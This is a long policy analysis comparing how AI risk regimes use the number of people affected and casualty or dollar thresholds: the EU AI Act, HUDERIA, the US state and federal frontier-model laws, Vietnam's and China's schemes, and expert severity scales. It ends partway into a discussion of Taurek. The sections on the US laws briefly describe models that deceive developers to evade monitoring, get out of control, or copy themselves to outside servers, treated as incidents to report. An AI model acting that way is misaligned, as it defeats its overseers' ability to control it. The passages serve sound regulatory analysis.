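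The Council of Europe suggests that any method of combining these factors should allow for both grave harm to a few people and slight harm to many. The parole tool is an example of the first and the shopping recommender of the second, so a team would have reason to examine both. HUDERIA does not settle which is worse. Teams and national authorities may use a formula, a risk matrix or a written judgement, so two of them could follow the guide and rank the systems in opposite orders.

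For democracy and the rule of law, the Council of Europe has a separate test, which focuses on effects that are both widespread and long-lasting, whether on people, institutions or society in general. A team could therefore record lasting damage to public trust in elections without having to show what each voter lost.

HUDERIA also measures a group's "level of exposure", which is the proportion of its members whom the system harms. Suppose one benefits system wrongly cuts off 900 of a town's 1,000 disabled claimants, and another wrongly cuts off 9,000 of a country's 1 million. The second system harms ten times as many people, but the level of exposure is 90% in the town and 0.9% in the country. The total doesn't show that disabled people in the town can hardly turn to one another for help, since almost all of them have lost their income.

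Assessors should also ask whether other systems with similar functions add to the same harm. If 1,000 employers each use a different tool that unfairly rejects 50 people a year, each tool looks minor, but together they unfairly reject 50,000 people a year.

### Unlisted harms and systems of different sizes

HUDERIA's questions are open-ended, whereas a list of uses covers only what lawmakers thought to include. Annex III has no entry for a chatbot that slants millions of conversations about politics or climate change, though that was one of the main worries behind the proposal to count users. The Commission can extend the list only within its eight areas, and the new ban on intimate images required an amendment to the Act.

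The draft guidelines close part of this gap. If a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. A popular chatbot could be classified as high-risk this way, but the classification would depend on how the provider describes it. A rival with just as many users could avoid that classification by clearly excluding the listed uses.

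The list also puts systems of very different sizes in the same tier. A tool that ranks 50 job applicants a year is high-risk, and so is one that ranks 5 million. Someone who starts from rights can defend this, because each of the 50 has as strong a claim to fair treatment as each of the 5 million. Requiring both providers to do the same amount of work is harder to defend. If a fault makes each system wrongly reject one applicant in 10,000, the larger system will wrongly reject 500 people a year, and the smaller one will average one every 200 years.

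Defenders of the list can reply that providers in the same tier don't all have to do the same work. Gasiola and colleagues explain that, under Article 8(1), the requirements vary with a system's purpose and the concrete risks it poses. Article 9 requires providers to assess those risks and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider of the smaller tool might reasonably rely on a manager to review every rejection, while the provider of the larger one might need continuous monitoring to find faults that would almost never show up in a sample of 50 applicants.

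This is a good answer for systems on the list, although it depends on providers estimating their own risks honestly. It doesn't help with unlisted minimal-risk systems, because the Act only encourages their providers to follow voluntary codes of conduct. The provider of a shopping recommender that grows from 5,000 customers to 40 million therefore has no high-risk duties to scale up.

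## The case for thresholds in deaths and dollars

System D, the unreleased model that might contribute to a million deaths, isn't covered by a user threshold or the EU's list of high-risk uses, but laws in California, New York and Illinois could cover it. These laws regulate frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models. They use a casualty threshold, which is the number of deaths or serious injuries above which a harm counts as catastrophic, along with a threshold for property damage.

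All three laws count possible victims rather than users, so they may cover even a model that nobody outside the company can use.

### One definition in three states

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, came first. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model, including storing it or using it in-house, will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

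- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of these things:

- gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
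- evades the control of its developer or user

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then rewrote it to match California's SB 53 more closely. The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats the definition almost word for word, as does SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) and the law firm MoFo's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

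All three statutes join the two figures with "or", although CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of AI laws, uses "and". An AI agent that stole $1.1 billion without hurting anyone would therefore qualify. Intangible property counts, but a fall in a company's share price does not. The statutes count deaths and serious injuries together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough, as would 51 serious injuries alone. They do not combine casualties with dollars, so an incident that killed 50 people and destroyed exactly $1 billion of property would fall just short of both thresholds.

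This comparison assumes that all four invented systems run on frontier models. The shopping recommender costs its users €80 million a year, but it would not qualify even with 15 times as many customers, because the loss builds up over millions of purchases. The parole tool would not qualify either, because loss of freedom is not death, injury or harm to property. A blackout might do more than $1 billion of damage, but an ordinary malfunction of the grid controller is not one of the three causes. System D would qualify if the deaths resulted from one of those causes and if a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 is "material", a word that none of the statutes defines.

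### Computation and revenue decide who has duties

Computation and revenue, not the casualty number, determine which developers these laws cover. All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. That is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

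Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new model and tell the state about certain incidents. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. If they assess the risk from using their models internally, they must send the state a summary, normally every three months. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit from 2028. The civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers.

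A developer's tier can therefore fail to match the danger its models pose. A company with $600 million in revenue and a model above the computation line has to publish a framework even if its tests find no catastrophic risk. Another company might use a tenth of the computation and discover that its model can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, yet have no duties under any of the three laws. The casualty threshold defines which harms covered developers should look for, but a higher forecast of deaths does not move any developer into a higher tier.

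California also requires an annual review of only one of the two kinds of number. Each year its Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer, considering whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can check. The review does not cover the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. SB 53 does not adjust the dollar figure for inflation either, so as prices rise, the law will gradually cover losses that are smaller in real terms.

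### The federal proposals of 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the privacy think tank FPF, the draft largely follows the states' definition of catastrophic risk but drops the requirement that the harm come from a single incident.

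The lawyer Bullock (2026) explained in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft was meant to attract comments, and its sponsors had not introduced it as a bill. In July they introduced its rules for frontier models separately, as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill restores the requirement of a single incident and keeps the thresholds of more than 50 people or more than $1 billion. It also makes small changes to the causes, such as adding help with cyber weapons.

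The bill has not become law. In September, the bill-tracking service LegiScan listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*FRONTIER Act*). The same month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

The AI company Anthropic (2026) published its own proposal in June. It recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's, but it would cover models trained with a tenth of the computation. All these plans use computation and money to decide who has duties:

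| Law or proposal | Training computation | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | Over 10^26 operations | No minimum for basic duties; over $500 million in yearly revenue for the rest |
| Great American AI Act draft | Over 10^26 operations | Over $50 million in revenue for any duties; a higher tier much like the states' |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 operations | No minimum for basic duties; two higher tiers based on revenue and AI spending over three years |
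| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 operations | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research spending |

The FRONTIER Act's second tier requires more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. Its third requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. A start-up might spend $2 billion a year on AI research, have no revenue yet and train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic's framework would cover it in full, because heavy spending is enough. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act would give it only the basic duties, and the Great American draft would exempt it, though its model could be equally dangerous in each case.

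The casualty threshold would have more force under the FRONTIER Act than it has under state law. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model or restrict its use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could not use this emergency power against a model that was likely to injure 40 people and cause little property damage.

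The bill also sets a standard for acceptable risk, which the state laws do not. Developers in the top tier would have to hire licensed outside verifiers to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Reaching more people could therefore help a developer pass this test. If two models carry the same risk but one helps 100 times as many people, that model could pass while the other fails.

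### Incidents that need no casualties

Developers have to report some incidents that hurt far fewer than 50 people. In all three states, they must report even a single injury if it results from a developer losing control of a model, or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights (the parameters that make up a trained model). They must also report one kind of incident that requires no injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count.

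The federal bill and Anthropic's framework require less harm before a developer has to report:

| Event | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights | Only if someone dies or is injured | No casualties needed | No casualties needed |
| Loss of control of a model | Only if someone dies or is injured | No casualties needed | Only if someone dies or is injured |
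| Deception that shows a higher catastrophic risk | No casualties needed | No casualties needed | No casualties needed |

FPF notes that the Great American draft did not require actual harm for an incident to count either, but that it left out deception.

The difference matters most for near misses. Suppose a model copies itself to a server outside the company, and engineers shut the copy down two days later, before it hurts anyone. The FRONTIER Act would require a report if this counts as a loss of control, a term the bill does not define. The state laws would require one only if the model had also deceived its developer in the way described. The state would probably learn as much from this escape as from one that injured someone.

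### Why supporters want a number

A narrow law can win support from people who disagree about most other AI risks. They may argue over whether a chatbot's answers are biased, but hardly anyone wants it to help build a biological weapon. The Office of Jay Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act focuses on the largest developers and the most advanced models. SB 53's findings likewise describe a need to track serious risks at the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed while more modest ones became law. This suggests that a narrow scope helped, although the bills differed in other ways too.

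A numerical threshold also limits how narrowly a company can define "catastrophic". On the scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts, a catastrophic physical harm meant more than a million deaths, about 20,000 times the states' casualty threshold. Without a figure in the statute, a developer could adopt a similar definition and leave an attack that might kill 10,000 people out of its framework.

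Because this threshold counts possible victims, developers can also apply it before anyone uses the model. A user threshold would cover System D only after its release, and perhaps only months later. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover the risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The shared definition also saves work, because one assessment of whether a model could contribute to more than 50 casualties can serve all three states.

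Supporters defend the light duties attached to the definition on similar grounds. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative-leaning think tank AEI, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. A casualty threshold fits this approach because it specifies the outcome to avoid and lets the developer choose the safeguards.

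But the two figures do not make the definition fully clear. None of the three statutes defines "serious injury" or explains when several linked attacks become a "single incident". Developers also have to forecast deaths rather than count them afterwards, and two careful teams could disagree about whether a model's advice makes a mass poisoning foreseeable. The statutes do not specify how probable a catastrophe must be before the risk is material, whereas regulators of other dangerous technologies often pair a number of deaths with a maximum yearly probability.

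Developers therefore have a lot of room in how they assess the risk. Bullock observes that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare-bones framework that describes its practices in general terms. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group for AI regulation, adds that California has no systematic way to check compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Illinois audits should help, but they test whether a developer has met the law's requirements, and a developer can follow its framework faithfully and still underestimate how many people its model could kill.

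### Objections to a legal body count

In laws that define catastrophe by casualties, the main duties concern foreseeable risk, so they apply before anyone is hurt rather than after the fifty-first victim. A large developer in California has to publish its framework even if no AI model ever kills anybody. The states' incident rules are weaker in this respect, because they require a report of most thefts and losses of control only after someone is injured. Legislators could remove that condition, as the FRONTIER Act would, without changing the casualty threshold.

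The choice of 50 is also hard to justify. The text of SB 53 gives no reason for it, and an earlier version set the threshold at more than 100 people with the same $1 billion, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. CSIS describes SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, as covering "mass casualties" or at least $500 million in damage. If SB 53's two thresholds mark equally bad outcomes, one casualty is equivalent to about $20 million in property damage, twice as much as in the earlier version. The casualty threshold also counts a serious injury the same as a death.

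Any cut-off will be somewhat arbitrary, but a speed limit of 50 can be useful even if nobody can show that 48 would be worse. The exact number matters least for the harms that most worry supporters of thresholds. An engineered virus that killed a million people would pass a threshold of 50, 100 or 10,000 deaths. The number matters more for smaller attacks, such as a chemical attack in a single building, where the death toll might fall on either side of the threshold.

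Suppose a model helps someone carry out such an attack and 49 people die, with no other serious injuries. The developer would still have had to assess that danger beforehand, because the same weapon could foreseeably have killed more people in a fuller building. The state laws do not settle whether it must also report the attack afterwards. They require a report when a catastrophic risk materialises. A developer could argue that 49 deaths are not a catastrophe, and a regulator could answer that the risk was catastrophic even though the toll turned out lower. If the model had instead escaped its developer's control and killed the 49 people itself, the developer would clearly have to report the incident.

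Repeated harms create a bigger gap. If a model contributed to 40 separate attacks that each killed 25 people, 1,000 people would die, but no single attack would pass the threshold. The Great American draft dropped the words "single incident", which would have made it easier to count the attacks together. A developer that foresaw the whole series would then have had to treat it as catastrophic.

Smaller models can fall entirely outside these laws, however many people they might kill. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as the large ones it targeted. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that such models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. CSIS reports that, by May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified three models above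 10^26 operations and about 15 between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU's systemic-risk tier would include all these models.

Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on a model's capabilities may eventually make more sense, because dangerous models may take less computation to train. The FRONTIER Act would instead use a computation threshold that the government could raise but not lower. The bill also requires its thresholds to capture developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If models trained with less computation than the threshold became dangerous, officials could not meet that requirement without a new law.

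### Harms that the American laws leave out

The casualty and dollar thresholds exclude most of what the EU's rules cover. CSIS concludes that the EU regulates more models, more risks and a wider set of harms than any American state law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights, both of which the American definitions leave out.

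The reporting deadlines in the EU's code depend on more than deaths. According to CSIS, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten for a person's death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The American dollar threshold can cover some damage to infrastructure and companies, but only if the loss exceeds $1 billion and has one of the three listed causes.

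Defenders of the American laws can reply that a law against one kind of harm does not make the others acceptable. Fraud, discrimination and unlawful detention have their own laws, and the three statutes add to existing legal duties instead of replacing them. A legislature could also pass a separate law on parole tools, written by people who understand parole, without asking frontier model developers to assess every harm software might cause.

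This reply depends on states being free to write those other laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop them from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk, but it would preserve laws on how organisations use AI, so a state could still regulate its use by parole boards. The Great American draft went further, blocking for three years any state law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. FPF warns that the line between development and use would be hard to draw for laws that affect how developers train or test models before release. Federal law might have overridden a state requirement that developers test models for racial bias before selling them to parole boards, even though the federal definition of catastrophic risk does not cover bias.

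## The case for using several criteria at once

A user threshold, the EU's list of high-risk uses and the American casualty thresholds each miss at least one of the four hypothetical systems. Some governments use several measures together, so that one may identify a system that another misses. On this view, the number of people affected should help determine a system's risk tier, but only alongside facts about the harm and the setting.

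One reason to combine measures is that failures affecting the same number of people can differ greatly in severity. An example from outside AI is the Beijing Municipal Government's *网络和信息系统分类表* ("Classification table for network and information systems"), which sorts the securities industry's computer systems into five classes. The class depends on what a failure would damage and how badly. Serious damage to investors' interests corresponds to class two, for example, and serious damage to national financial security to class four. A broker's system that averaged more than a million active users a day over the last 20 trading days belongs in class four if it handles real-time trading, class three if it sells funds, and class two if customers only open accounts or look up information on it. An exchange's central auction system belongs in class five however many users it has.

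The number of users still matters within each function. A broker's real-time trading system drops to class three if it has fewer than a million daily users, and to class two if it has fewer than 100,000.

### Vietnam's three criteria

Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since 1 March 2026, sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk. Decree 142, which took effect on 1 May, explains how. According to Viet Law's *Update Decree 142/2026/ND-CP guiding the Artificial Intelligence Law in Vietnam*, a law firm's summary, the decree has three criteria for high risk:

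- impact: the potential to damage life, health, property, human rights or public and national interests, together with how automated the system is and how far people can supervise it
- field of use: whether the system operates in an essential sector or one directly related to public interests
- scale: the range of users, the size of the affected population, or the degree of connection to critical technical infrastructure

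A system needs to meet only one of the criteria. A threshold based only on the number of users would miss the grid controller, which has one user. The scale criterion avoids this mistake because the controller affects 3 million people. Either that reach or its connection to critical infrastructure could be enough for it to qualify.

Read literally, the criteria would make all three deployed hypothetical systems high-risk. The recommender has 40 million users, the parole tool threatens human rights, and the grid controller meets every criterion. The unreleased model would not be classified, because the duty to classify does not apply to foundation (general-purpose) models.

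Criteria this broad could also cover a lot of harmless software. Viet An Law gives no figure for how many users are enough, and it warns that a provider who misclassifies a system faces legal liability. The Ministry of Science and Technology offers an optional electronic tool to help providers classify their systems, but a small firm would still have less certainty than under a fixed number of users.

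### What the count does once a list exists

The Prime Minister's Decision 33 replaced much of this judgement with a list. China Briefing's *46 High-Risk AI Systems to Face Enhanced Regulatory Oversight in Vietnam* dates the decision to 30 June 2026 and counts 31 systems in transport, seven in ethnic and religious affairs, three in education, two each in healthcare and banking, and one in judicial proceedings. The listed systems include traffic signal controllers, tools that rank students automatically, and software that approves or rejects loans without a human decision.

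To count as high-risk, a system must fit a specific description in the decision's appendix, not just operate in one of these sectors (Rahmat Lim & Partners, *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors*, 2026). The recommender fits none of the descriptions. The parole tool doesn't either, because the only judicial entry covers large-scale biometric systems in civil cases of public interest. The grid controller is probably not covered either, since energy is not among the six sectors, although China Briefing's summary of the transport entries also mentions "other critical infrastructure". Yet each of these three systems meets at least one of the decree's criteria.

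The number of people affected may still have helped the government choose what to list. In June, before the decision took effect, Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026) observed that the latest draft list seemed to follow the decree's criteria. Counting the people affected could help explain why transport dominates the list, because a fault in air traffic control endangers many people at once. But such a fault also endangers their lives, so the impact criterion could have produced the same entries without any count.

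Some entries also still refer to size. The judicial entry covers only "large-scale" biometric systems, so a provider has to work out how many people make a system large-scale. One of the banking entries covers automated "high-value" transactions, where size is measured in money rather than people.

Providers of medium- and high-risk systems must also describe the affected users in a dossier before deployment. The ministry could use those dossiers to see which systems reach the most people when it revises the list. However, low-risk systems need no dossier, and they are the most likely to grow large without the ministry noticing.

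Growth alone will rarely change a system's tier. Tilleke & Gibbins note that providers must reclassify a system after a significant change that materially alters its risk profile, and growth from 5,000 users to 40 million might qualify. But a recommender that grew this much would still not match any entry on the list. For most systems, then, the number of users now matters when officials write the list, but companies hardly need to consider it when they apply the list.

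### Application scale in China

China includes the number of people affected among its factors for grading AI risk and asks each sector's regulators to work out the details. The national computer emergency response centre and TC260, a standards committee under the country's internet regulator, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025. The framework isn't binding, and the official announcement, reproduced in English in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, describes it as a technical document that explores methods of grading risk.

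*TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists three factors for grading risk: the application scenario, the system's level of intelligence and the application scale. Together they place a risk in one of five levels: low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe the scheme as high-level and "a bit bureaucratic", and mention a call for sector regulators to adapt it to their own fields.

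"Scale" can cover more than the number of users. According to the framework, a defect in an open-source model can spread to the systems that other developers build from it. Suppose 200 companies download such a model and each builds a service for 50,000 people. The model has only 200 direct users, but a shared defect could reach 10 million people. A bank regulator might reasonably count customers, while a regulator of software suppliers would learn more by counting the products that depend on a model.

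Sheehan and Singer report that, ten days after the framework's release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal grading standard. The draft appeared in July 2026 and is open for comment until September 2027. According to China Briefing, it classifies an application by its scenario, its task (such as generating content or controlling equipment) and its intelligence, then grades it by the probability and severity of the risk. Scale is no longer one of the three headings, but it could still affect the grade through severity. China Briefing also advises companies to design the scope of a deployment with a target tier in mind, which suggests that size may still matter.

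When the criteria give conflicting results, the highest and strictest applicable standard in the draft determines the overall level. An application that ranked low for physical safety but major for ethics would presumably count as major. National standards of this kind are usually voluntary, but Chinese regulators often use them as a benchmark when enforcing binding laws.

### A severity scale for ten kinds of harm

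Conflicting results are common because harms come in different units. The severity scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their 272 experts deals with this by describing five levels separately for each of ten kinds of harm. Half of them appear here:

| Level | Physical harm | Privacy | Human and civil rights | Financial loss | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Contained breach of basic data | Minor inconveniences at most | Under $10,000 | Brief local disruption |
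| Minor | Injuries but no deaths | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Significant or severe restrictions on thousands of people | $10,000 to $1 million | City-wide power cut |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Major or widespread violations affecting thousands | $1 million to $100 million | Several towns lose services |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | Breach affecting over 1 million people, or worse | Systematic violations affecting hundreds of thousands to millions | $100 million to $10 billion | Several cities without power |
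| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy | Global catastrophe affecting millions across continents | $100 billion or more | Several countries without power |

Toxic content is the only other harm the scale measures by the number of people affected, with entries for content that affects thousands. It measures property damage in dollars and environmental damage by how far nature can recover. It describes levels of unequal treatment and damage to democratic norms only in words, such as "apartheid-like conditions" or an authoritarian takeover.

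At $1.20 to the euro, the recommender's €80 million a year is about $96 million, which would count as a substantial financial loss. Over the five years that the experts had to consider, it would come to about $480 million, which is severe. The rating rises because the assessor counts more years, although nobody loses more per year.

The grid controller is harder to place. If the 3 million people who lose power live in one large city, the blackout matches the "minor" example, but if they live in several cities, it matches the "severe" one. The infrastructure column measures how widely a failure spreads geographically, so the level can rise by two while the number of people affected stays the same.

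The parole tool doesn't fit any level of the rights column. It wrongly holds 30 people a year, and a year of wrongful detention is far worse than the minor inconveniences at the lowest level, but every higher level requires at least thousands of people. To place the tool, an assessor would have to ignore either the gravity of the harm or the number of people affected. A separate column for rights can therefore still miss a grave harm to a few people if its levels depend on a head count.

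In three rounds between September and November 2025, each expert spread 100 percentage points across the five levels for every risk within their expertise, first assuming business as usual and then assuming pragmatic efforts to reduce the harm. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds. Each distribution covered all the columns at once, so an expert who expected a severe loss of money and a minor loss of privacy had to decide how severe the combination was. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have concentrated on one kind of harm, perhaps because it was easier to quantify.

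The wording of the levels affected the answers too. In a trial with six experts, the catastrophic level for financial losses began at $10 billion. The team raised it to $100 billion because some AI risks already seemed to cause more than $10 billion in losses every year, but then a $50 billion loss didn't fit any level. In the final results, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual, but Saeri and colleagues caution that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% line.

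### Adding, multiplying or taking the worst score

A regulator that uses several criteria needs a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule can change the tier even when everyone agrees on the scores. Suppose a regulator scores both gravity and the number of people exposed from 1 to 5. Exposure scores 1 for up to 10,000 people and one point more for each tenfold increase, up to 5 for more than 10 million. For gravity, the recommender scores 1 because it costs each person a couple of euros, a power cut without deaths scores 2, and a year of wrongful detention scores 5.

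| System | Gravity | People exposed | Scores added | Scores multiplied | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: shopping recommender | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| B: parole tool | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| C: grid controller | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

Adding the scores produces a three-way tie, so all three systems share a tier wherever the regulator draws the line. Multiplying them puts the grid controller first, because two middling scores have a larger product than a high and a low score with the same sum. Taking each system's worst score puts the grid controller last. The top tier would contain only the grid controller if it required a product of at least 8, but only the other two systems if it required a score of 5 on either criterion.

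Multiplying the scores reflects the sensible idea that extra victims count for more when each is hurt more badly. If the parole tool moved up one band in the number of people, its product would rise from 5 to 10, while moving the recommender up or down one band would change its product by only 1. But the scores are only labels for bands. A system with a score of 4 for people typically affects about a hundred times as many people as one with a score of 2, rather than twice as many. Adding the scores, as the Turing Institute's proposal does, therefore comes closer to multiplying the real quantities.

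Taking the worst score avoids arithmetic and stops a good result on one criterion from cancelling a bad result on another. Vietnam's "one or more" test and China's draft standard both work roughly this way. The drawback is that adding a criterion can move systems up a tier but never down. If each criterion independently flagged a random 10% of systems, three criteria would flag 27% and ten would flag 65%. Real criteria overlap, so the growth would be slower, but a regulator that kept adding criteria could still end up with a top tier too large to supervise. Requiring a system to meet all three criteria would make the top tier too small, because under the same assumptions only one system in 1,000 would qualify.

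The choice of criteria can matter more than the rule. If the regulator also scored likelihood, the recommender and the parole tool would each get 5, because they do harm every year. The grid controller would get 1, because a blackout is expected once in a thousand years, and it would then come last under all three rules.

### Whether the weights are arbitrary

Critics can object that a combined score only looks objective. No one has established how many privacy breaches equal a death, yet the Delphi scale puts a breach affecting just over a million people at the same level as a disaster that kills hundreds of thousands. Saeri and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their top level, which groups an authoritarian regime that can never be removed with more than one million deaths. They note that such a regime might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead. An official could also choose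 weights that put a system in the tier they wanted.

A rule with a single criterion also involves a choice of weights, because it gives everything else a weight of zero. A threshold of a million users treats a year in prison and a €2 overcharge the same, which is harder to defend than almost any rough weighting. Publishing the weights in advance also makes them easier to challenge. A critic of the Turing proposal can see exactly how many points it gives for 40 million people and argue for more.

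A regulator can also test how much the weights matter. In the example above, let the total be the gravity score plus the score for people multiplied by a weight, *w*.

| Weight on people (*w*) | A: shopping recommender | B: parole tool | C: grid controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 11 | 7 | 10 |

The order is parole tool, grid controller, recommender for any weight below 1, and the reverse for any weight above 1. The regulator therefore only needs to decide whether a tenfold increase in people affected matters more or less than one step in gravity, not set a precise weight. People who would set the weight at 1.5 and at 3 can agree on the ranking.

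In many comparisons even that is unnecessary. A hospital triage system that could fatally misjudge any of 20 million patients would score 5 on both criteria and rank above all three systems, whatever positive weights were used. The ranking depends on the weights only when one system is worse on gravity and another is worse on numbers. The test identifies such cases without determining which system should rank higher.

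Better scales could narrow the disagreement. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate study in which experts would agree on what belongs at each level of severity. Such a study might settle whether a city-wide blackout is a minor harm, though AI experts have no special authority on how much a year of someone's freedom is worth.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who or what is counted | Number set | What the count decides |
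|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Extent of use and people potentially harmed | None | Helps decide whether to change the list; does not classify individual systems |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Registered business users and end-users | 10,000 business users in the EU; none for end-users | Two of seven criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk |
| EU AI Act: serious incidents | People killed or seriously harmed in health | One | Whether the provider must report; other harms can also trigger a report |
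| EU Digital Services Act | Monthly users in the EU | 45 million | Extra duties for online platforms |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | People affected | None | Helps determine how serious an infringement is |
| Röttger and colleagues' proposal | Active users of a model | In the millions | One criterion for systemic risk |
| UN Guiding Principles | People affected | None | One of three parts of severity |
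| Turing Institute proposal | People affected, directly or indirectly | Bands divided at 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million | Up to 2 of 10 points; over 100,000 people for ten years can trigger a full assessment |
| HUDERIA | People affected, and the share of a group harmed | None | One factor in assessing each harm |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Deaths and serious injuries | More than 50, or over $1 billion in damage | Which risks covered developers must address, not which developers the law covers |
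| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Deaths and serious injuries | More than 50, or over $1 billion in damage | Which risks count as catastrophic, and so when emergency powers are available |
| Great American AI Act (draft) and Anthropic's framework | Deaths and serious injuries | Broadly as in the state laws | Which risks count as catastrophic |
| Vietnam: Decree 142 | Users or affected population, with infrastructure links as an alternative | No general figure | One of three criteria for high risk |
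| Vietnam: Decision 33 | Mostly nothing; a few entries refer to size | "Large-scale" for court biometrics | Whether a system fits those entries |
| China: Framework 2.0 | Application scale | For sector regulators to adapt | One of three factors in a five-level grade |
| China: draft grading standard | No separate heading for scale | None | May affect the grade through severity |
| China: securities systems table | Average daily active users | 1,000, 100,000 and 1 million for real-time trading | The class of a broker's system, depending on its function |
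| Delphi severity scale | People harmed, for four of ten kinds of harm | Varies, from 1 casualty to over 1 million deaths | The severity level for those kinds of harm |

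## Whether many small harms outweigh a few grave ones

The shopping recommender takes €2 a year from each of 40 million people, while the parole tool takes a year of freedom from each of 30 people. Counting the people affected does not settle which does more harm, and HUDERIA leaves that ranking to its assessors. The underlying question, which philosophers call aggregation, is whether harms to different people can be added into totals and the totals compared.

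### The price of a wrongful year in prison

An economist might compare the two systems by putting a monetary value on each year of wrongful imprisonment. The parole tool's 30 lost years outweigh the recommender's €80 million a year only if each lost year is valued at more than about €2.7 million (€80 million divided by 30).

| Value of a wrongful year | Parole tool's yearly total | Larger loss | Shoppers needed to match the parole tool |
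|---|---|---|---|
| €42,000 | €1.3 million | Recommender | 630,000 |
| €1 million | €30 million | Recommender | 15 million |
| €2.7 million | €80 million | Equal | 40 million |
| €5 million | €150 million | Parole tool | 75 million |

The first value is roughly what American federal law allows in compensation, which is up to $50,000 for each year of unjust imprisonment, or twice that for someone sentenced to death. But a government pays compensation after the harm is done, and many people would refuse to spend a year in prison for that sum. The €80 million that shoppers lose to the recommender also overstates the loss to society, because some of it goes to the sellers as profit, whereas nobody gains the year that a prisoner loses.

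A tier based on the number of users ranks the recommender first whichever of these values is right, so the officials who set the threshold never have to choose among them.

### Taurek's coin

Some philosophers would reject the whole table. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, imagined having a limited supply of a drug that six dying people need. One of them needs all of it, and the other five need a fifth each. If all six were strangers, Taurek would flip a coin, which gives each person a 50% chance of living. He would do the same for a choice between saving fifty people and saving one.

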